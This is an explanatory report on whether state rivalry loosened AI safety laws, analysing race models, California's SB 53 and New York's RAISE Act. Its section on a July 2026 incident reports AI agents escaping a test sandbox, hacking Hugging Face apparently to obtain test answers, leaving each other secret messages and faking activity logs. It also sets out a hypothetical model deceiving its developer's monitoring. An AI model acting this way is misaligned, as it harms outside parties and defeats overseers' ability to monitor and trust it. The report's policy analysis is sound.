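# AI safety rules that tightened despite geopolitical competition since 2024

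## What would show that competition between states loosens AI safety rules?

AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence, to limit serious harm. Some cover the most capable models and dangers such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Others cover particular uses, such as hiring decisions or chatbots that children talk to. Companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*), but the risks reach every country.

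Both governments treat leadership in AI as a source of national power. Many policymakers and commentators infer that neither can risk strict rules and that other countries will have to avoid them too. The simplest version of this view, the uniform-loosening claim, is that competition between states loosens AI safety rules in every competing jurisdiction.

The record since 2024 is mixed. California, New York, the European Union and South Korea have adopted new duties or begun to apply them, and several governments have acted on chatbots that children use. Meanwhile, the US federal government dropped safety rules and the EU postponed some of its own. How strongly these events support or undermine the claim that competition loosens safety rules depends on how the claim is worded and what counts as a stricter rule.

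### How a race between states could loosen rules

In economics and political science, a race to the bottom is a cycle in which governments undercut each other's standards. Radaelli described the cycle in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (2004). One country lowers its standards to attract capital and skilled workers from other countries. Those countries lose business, tax revenue and people, so they lower their standards too. All of them end up worse off than if they had agreed on common standards.

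This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two governments each choose strict or loose rules. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3. If both are loose, each gets 2. If only one is loose, it gets 4 and the strict one gets 1. Each government gets one point more from loose rules whatever the other does, so both choose them and each gets 2 instead of 3.

Economists have looked for regulatory races and found few. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. For a race to occur, they argue, firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must write rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". Radaelli had reached a similar view, citing a review of many studies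 in which environmental regulation had no significant effect on where companies invested.

AI developers cannot move easily either. In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, Smuha (2021) noted that they depend on large energy infrastructure and face legal obstacles to relocating and tightening immigration rules. Smuha also expected the race to build AI to lead to a race to regulate it, because governments hoped that clear rules would win public trust and speed up adoption. That second race could improve protections or eliminate them. Smuha judged in 2021 that the feared race to the bottom had not yet fully materialised, but that was before ChatGPT and before the US government changed course in January 2025.

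Rivalry over AI can also lead a government to loosen safety rules when it expects its developers to stay at home but fall behind. If competition loosens the rules, officials first come to believe that safety duties will slow their own developers or drive them abroad. They then repeal the duties, delay them or decline to pass them. Rival governments see the looser rules, fear the same outcome for their own developers and cut their own rules, which gives the first government a reason to cut again.

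*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal model of a race to build AI. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

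When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is how much the teams care about beating each other. Lowering safety also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n* for *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and disaster strikes half the time. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk rises to 80%. If the two teams care only half as much about beating each other (*e* = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk is zero.

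Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whether rivalry reduces safety depends on how many rivals there are, how hostile they are and how much a team gains by cutting corners. The model also assumes that precautions slow development. It describes development teams, not governments writing laws, so applying it to legislation requires assuming that governments behave like the teams or let the teams decide how fast to go.

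Some officials do cite competition as a reason for lighter AI regulation. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", credited an open regulatory environment for America's lead and promised to keep that lead (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The line that drew most attention, which opens The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Also in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

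*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Cruz as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", Abiri's term for the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers down, and that moving faster makes a country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three. Competition can loosen safety rules even if the assumptions are false, because a government that believes them will still cut its rules.

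When a government does loosen its rules, it is harder to tell whether rivalry is the cause, because companies that want lighter regulation have good reason to talk about China. Abiri cites a 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned that state AI laws could hurt competitiveness and national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the story of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that race dynamics feed directly into lobbying for deregulation. On that view, rivalry helps loosen rules by encouraging lobbying. But the same companies might have lobbied just as hard without a foreign rival, using another argument.

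Governments can also pressure each other directly. Vance told the Paris audience that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. A country that loosens its rules because of such a warning is yielding to a stronger state, whether or not it fears losing a race. An article in Lawfare on the G7's 2025 statement on AI listed the Trump administration's influence first among the reasons democracies had turned away from AI's risks. It listed geopolitical competition separately, along with industry pressure and AI's growing record of success.

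### Three versions of the claim

The uniform-loosening claim, as worded above, covers every competing jurisdiction, so one clear counterexample refutes it. A counterexample would be a jurisdiction that made its rules stricter while competing and kept them.

Defenders of the claim can still argue that California and the EU are not really competing. California has no army or foreign policy, and Schwab and colleagues classify the EU as hosting no developer at the frontier. But California is home to several of the leading developers and would be the first to suffer if strict rules drove them out, and the EU has declared that it wants to be a global leader in AI. If neither counts as a competitor, the claim covers only the national governments in Washington and Beijing, rather than competing jurisdictions in general.

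A more modest version is that most competing jurisdictions loosen their rules on balance. This majority version can survive any number of individual counterexamples. To test it, someone has to choose the jurisdictions before knowing how they turned out, record what each one tightened and loosened, and decide how to weigh the changes. (Does a federal repeal in the United States count for more than a new statute in a country with no large developer?)

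No survey yet does all of this. Schwab and colleagues come close in one respect, since they mapped twenty jurisdictions and recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. But the survey deliberately leaves out the United States and China, and it covers a single date, 30 July 2026, so it cannot show whether rules were tightening or loosening.

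The counterfactual version of this claim is that competition between states makes AI safety rules looser than they would otherwise have been. A country can pass its strictest AI law ever and still fit this description if it would have passed a stricter one without the competition. Radaelli mentions research on the EU that used the same logic to identify policies where standards would have been higher if governments had not been competing.

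The counterfactual version of the claim, that rules would be stricter without the rivalry, can only be tested indirectly because nobody can observe that world. It would be supported if a bill was cut back soon after its opponents raised the subject of China, and the lawmakers who cut it gave that as their reason. It would also be supported if rules for frontier developers fared worse than rules in areas where no country is racing, such as child protection. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since child protection is popular for reasons unrelated to China, and lawmakers also trim bills because of cost, lobbying or doubts about their legal powers. A weakened bill by itself therefore does little to prove the claim. Passing a new law does little to refute it, because the law might have been stricter without the rivalry.

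### Compute thresholds and preemption

Several of the laws identify the most powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The California and New York laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many.

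Only developers with a great deal of money can cross that compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues use estimates that still place Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which both train general-purpose models, below it. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but it does not measure danger directly, and a smaller model can still be harmful.

In the United States, Congress can preempt state law, which means that when it legislates within its powers, it can bar the states from regulating the same subject. If Congress preempted a state's AI law and put nothing in its place, companies would have fewer duties even though no state had chosen to loosen its rules. Abiri reports that Google asked in 2025 for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models.

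### When a rule counts as a tightening

A tightening is a new or stricter legal duty, measured against earlier law rather than what companies were already doing. A law that requires developers to publish safety plans is a tightening even if most of them already do so, because they can no longer choose to stop.

The duty should also be binding, with penalties for breaching it. Voluntary guidance can describe good practice in more detail than any statute, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. For this reason, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, assess a policy's legal force separately from its content.

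A strict rule for hospitals or banks that use AI is weak evidence about the effect of competition between states if the rule doesn't cover the companies training the leading models. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, most duties fall on businesses that deploy or buy AI systems, and no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

Finally, the rule has to take effect and last. Legislatures often set a starting date years ahead, which leaves time to reconsider. The EU revised the schedule for several of its requirements before they applied. Prabhakar and colleagues note that their method covers only a policy's written provisions, not whether anyone enforces them. A law that has taken effect but has never led to a penalty only partly passes this test.

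Even a law that meets all of these conditions can look strict or weak depending on the comparison. Suppose a country has no law on advanced AI. A legislator proposes a demanding bill, developers object, and parliament passes a reduced version. The result is stricter than having no law but weaker than the original bill.

| | Old law | First bill | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety audit | None | Every year | None |
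| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 2 days | 30 days |
| Maximum fine | None | $40 million | $2 million |

The new law is stricter than the old one, since developers must now report serious incidents and can be fined if they fail to. This counts against the claim that every competing jurisdiction loosens its rules. However, the law is much weaker than the first bill, which included an audit requirement. The loss of that requirement might support the claim that rules would be stricter without competition, but only if it was dropped out of fear of a foreign rival. The first bill is also an imperfect baseline, since sponsors sometimes ask for more than they expect to get.

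China's 2023 rules for generative AI softened between the draft and the final version. According to Abiri, the final version dropped a blanket licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could not realistically meet. It kept mandatory security assessments and the requirement to file algorithms with the authorities. Someone who looked only at what changed would see deregulation and miss the binding duties that remained.

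A list of laws that became stricter is also a selected sample, because whoever compiles it looks for tightened rules. If forty of fifty jurisdictions loosened their rules and ten tightened them, the ten would make an impressive list and would refute the claim that every jurisdiction loosens its rules, but it would still be true that most do. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly warn that the eight jurisdictions they compare, which they chose for variety, "cannot establish global prevalence". Including loosened rules makes the picture fairer, but a handful of prominent cases still cannot show how common either change is among the world's governments.

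## What does California's SB 53 require, and has it been enforced?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents to the state. It took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 tightened the rules because California had no such law before, but it is much weaker than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By early December 2026, the state had not announced any penalties under SB 53. When California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a cyberattack by the company's own AI agents, the front page of the complaint cited two other laws.

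### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed SB 1047 with bipartisan support in late August 2024, when Congress had passed nothing comparable (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). The bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch to shut a model down. Some models would have needed safety tests before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

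OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. That objection supports a broader law, so it does not explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also covers only models above a size threshold, and its heavier duties fall only on companies with high revenue. A more likely explanation is that SB 53 required far less of developers.

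After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose principles for regulating frontier models. On 17 June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took a "trust but verify" approach. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get the power to check their claims. This should also produce better evidence for later laws. Three weeks after the report came out, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations (Office of Senator Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

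SB 53 uses a revenue threshold, against the experts' advice. They had cautioned against basing coverage on company size because small companies can build powerful and risky models, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### What the bill lost before it passed

SB 53 has no kill switch and no outside audits. An earlier version did require audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them in amendments dated 5 September 2025, about a week before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis, lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". These are the main ones:

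| | SB 53 before the September amendments | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the heavier duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Reportable incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Some of those categories now require actual harm |
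| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Updating which developers are covered | Attorney general could issue regulations | A state agency advises the legislature |

The amendments followed lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Whether rivalry with China influenced them is harder to establish. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis written for the floor vote, quotes at length from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The groups cite DeepSeek to argue that the law should also cover risky models from small companies, and they warn that foreign adversaries might steal the risk summaries that developers send to the state. They do not argue that strict rules would help China compete. Their other complaints concern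 trade secrets, large fines for paperwork errors and the lack of a 60-day period to correct a violation.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill, citing competition between companies rather than countries. It wrote that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law that binds all developers removes the advantage one could gain by cutting back.

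The letters are good evidence that industry pressure weakened SB 53, but they offer little evidence that fear of China did. Legislators may have had motives that don't appear in the letters, and someone who argues that regulation will chill the AI economy may also be worried about foreign rivals without saying so.

The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Illinois and New York (with its RAISE Act) have since adopted similar laws.

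### Who and what the law covers

A frontier developer is any company that trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions and the duties below come from the text of the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws.

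Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of the following:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
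- The model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and drops in a company's share price. It also does not cover many ordinary harms, such as a model helping criminals steal $300 million or giving thousands of people bad medical advice.

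### One model release, duty by duty

Suppose a fictional company, Norvane, had revenue of $800 million in 2026 and already has a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. In 2027 it improves the model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, using another 2 × 10^25 operations. The law counts the original training and later modifications together, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and Norvane is now a large frontier developer.

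Norvane must first publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how Norvane decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also explain how Norvane manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

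The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. Norvane must describe its approach to outside assessment, for example, but may decide how much to use. However, it must comply with the framework it publishes. If Norvane promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, skipping the test is a violation. Norvane can drop the promise, as long as it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. It must review the whole framework at least once a year.

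Norvane's engineers use the new model for several months before customers get it. During that time, Norvane must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless Norvane notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public does not see them.

Norvane must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way for the public to contact the developer. Because Norvane is a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger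 security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Three weeks later, on 20 June, Norvane discovers that the model has deceived the company's monitoring system. Whether it has to report this depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
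- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

If the deception meets the last definition, Norvane has until 5 July, 15 days after discovery, to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Norvane has to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with names removed.

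Norvane also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

If Norvane skips the biological weapons test and an employee who assesses such risks finds out, she can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and Norvane may not punish her for it. If she sues for retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to how Norvane treated her, Norvane must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Norvane must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

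These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors who do the same work and employees in unrelated roles such as sales, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking. Winshell criticised this narrowing in another article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

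Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and a court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If a court found that Norvane had broken its framework and then lied about it, and counted two violations, Norvane would pay at most $2 million, or 0.25% of its annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it would not apply to a company with revenue of $400 million, though that company would still have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents.

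### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Two months after the law passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The first public accusation came from the Midas Project, a nongovernmental watchdog group. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) described both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding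 their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read its framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that its tests for long-range autonomy were indirect and not definitive. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

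The case depends on what the framework required on the day of release. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's honest belief in a different reading would not obviously be a defence. If the wording was ambiguous, a court would have to decide how much freedom a company has to interpret rules it wrote for itself. Allowing a lot of freedom would give developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

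Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules. To measure how well some of its models could hack, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. AI agents running on the models escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported.

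OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody reported any of these.

The deception category is less clear. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED explained the gap partly by saying that SB 53 excludes this kind of evaluation. Late in August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. California could argue that this was deception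 aimed at the developer's monitoring. It would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, a phrase the statute does not explain. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but he had an interest in saying so because he sponsored the bill and was campaigning for Congress on AI safety. The argument about audits is easier to check. METR and Redwood could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards or response had been adequate. A legal duty to admit outside auditors might have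 prevented OpenAI from setting such limits, depending on its details. It is unclear whether an annual audit would have prevented the attack.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

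The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about both. It says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

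The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which allows the state to act against conduct that harms or endangers the community. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53.

SB 53 could still be relevant because the unfair competition law prohibits unlawful practices, which lets the state use it to sue over a breach of another statute. Some of the accusations also resemble breaches of duties under SB 53, in particular that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

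Even so, California led with general laws in its most important case about a frontier developer, and the text of SB 53 suggests why. The law contains no direct duty to keep a dangerous model contained during testing. It requires a developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use and then do what it described, so the state would have to find a specific promise that OpenAI broke. SB 53's penalty clause also provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation, while California is asking for abatement and an injunction, court orders that could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 does not rule out such orders, since it states that its duties add to those under other laws.

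The suit shows that California was willing to confront a leading American developer during the international AI race. It does not tighten the rules, because the state is applying existing laws.

OpenAI had not publicly answered the allegations by the day of the filing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked the company for comment and reported no response. In its account of the attack in July, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during evaluations and its monitoring of internal tests. A spokesperson also said at the time that the company was in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

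Advocacy groups had filed a separate suit on 12 November. Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, because only the attorney general can bring those cases under the statute.

### Attempts to close the reporting gap

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. The company had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it, and The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would fit the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover a model that escaped its test environment and harmed nobody outside the company.

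The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was doubtful that any amendment could pass in time. On 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve.

Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left the attack on Hugging Face unreported.

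## How does New York's RAISE Act differ from California's law?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) copies most of California's SB 53, often word for word. The main differences concern oversight. Developers in New York will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and they will answer to a new office that can write rules and keeps a register of large developers. The act lacks SB 53's whistleblower section. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law. The legislature first passed a stronger bill, which barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

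### From the first draft to the final law

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (March 2025), required annual independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. A first violation could cost a developer up to 5% of what it had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and later violations up to 15%.

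All of this had been removed from the bill before the vote. Bores said that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Both chambers passed the revised bill on 12 June 2025, as the legislative database Open States records.

The text that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither the audit requirement nor the whistleblower section. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* incorrectly lists both among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also incorrectly states that New York had passed an audit requirement.

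Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January 2026 and passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the act's entire text and replaced it.

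The December version was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The stronger text therefore seems to have been formally in force for eight days before the amendment loosened it, though it had been clear since December that a replacement was coming.

### What the amendments cut

The most important loss was the ban on dangerous releases. The June bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The bill also required appropriate safeguards before deployment and let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance.

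The final text, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), omits both the ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. Its section on violations provides for fines but no longer mentions court orders. As in California, a developer must describe its precautions and follow that description. The act does not give the state power to declare those precautions inadequate.

The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The June bill covered stolen model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The event had to be demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could plausibly have met that definition. The final act uses California's four categories, three of which require actual harm. New York would therefore face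 the same argument as California over whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception.

The June bill also gave the state more to inspect, through two provisions that were later removed. One required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The other let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

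The new test for who counts as a large developer has a less one-sided effect. The June bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final act uses California's test, which is revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As under SB 53, a company that has raised billions of dollars and trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing now has only the lighter duties and is not subject to the main penalties.

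The June bill counted a model as a frontier model only if it had used more than 10^26 operations and its final training run had cost more than $100 million. If ten thousand chips reach that number of operations in about 116 days and rent for $3 an hour each, the run costs about $84 million, so the June bill would not have covered the model. The final act has no cost test and would cover it. The June bill also included some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The final act doesn't mention distillation.

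The maximum fine for a developer's first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for each later violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
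| Main duties | Publish a safety protocol, have appropriate safeguards, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and internal risks, register | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and internal risks, protect whistleblowers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
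| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

### Where New York goes beyond California

Norvane, the fictional developer from the section on SB 53, discovered on 20 June 2027 that its model had deceived the company's monitoring system. It would have until 5 July to report this under California's law, but only until 23 June under New York's, which requires a report within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Norvane would probably have to report before it understood the cause, but New York's act lets it file an amended report later.

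Every three months, Norvane must also send New York summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state, but in New York it needs the regulator's agreement.

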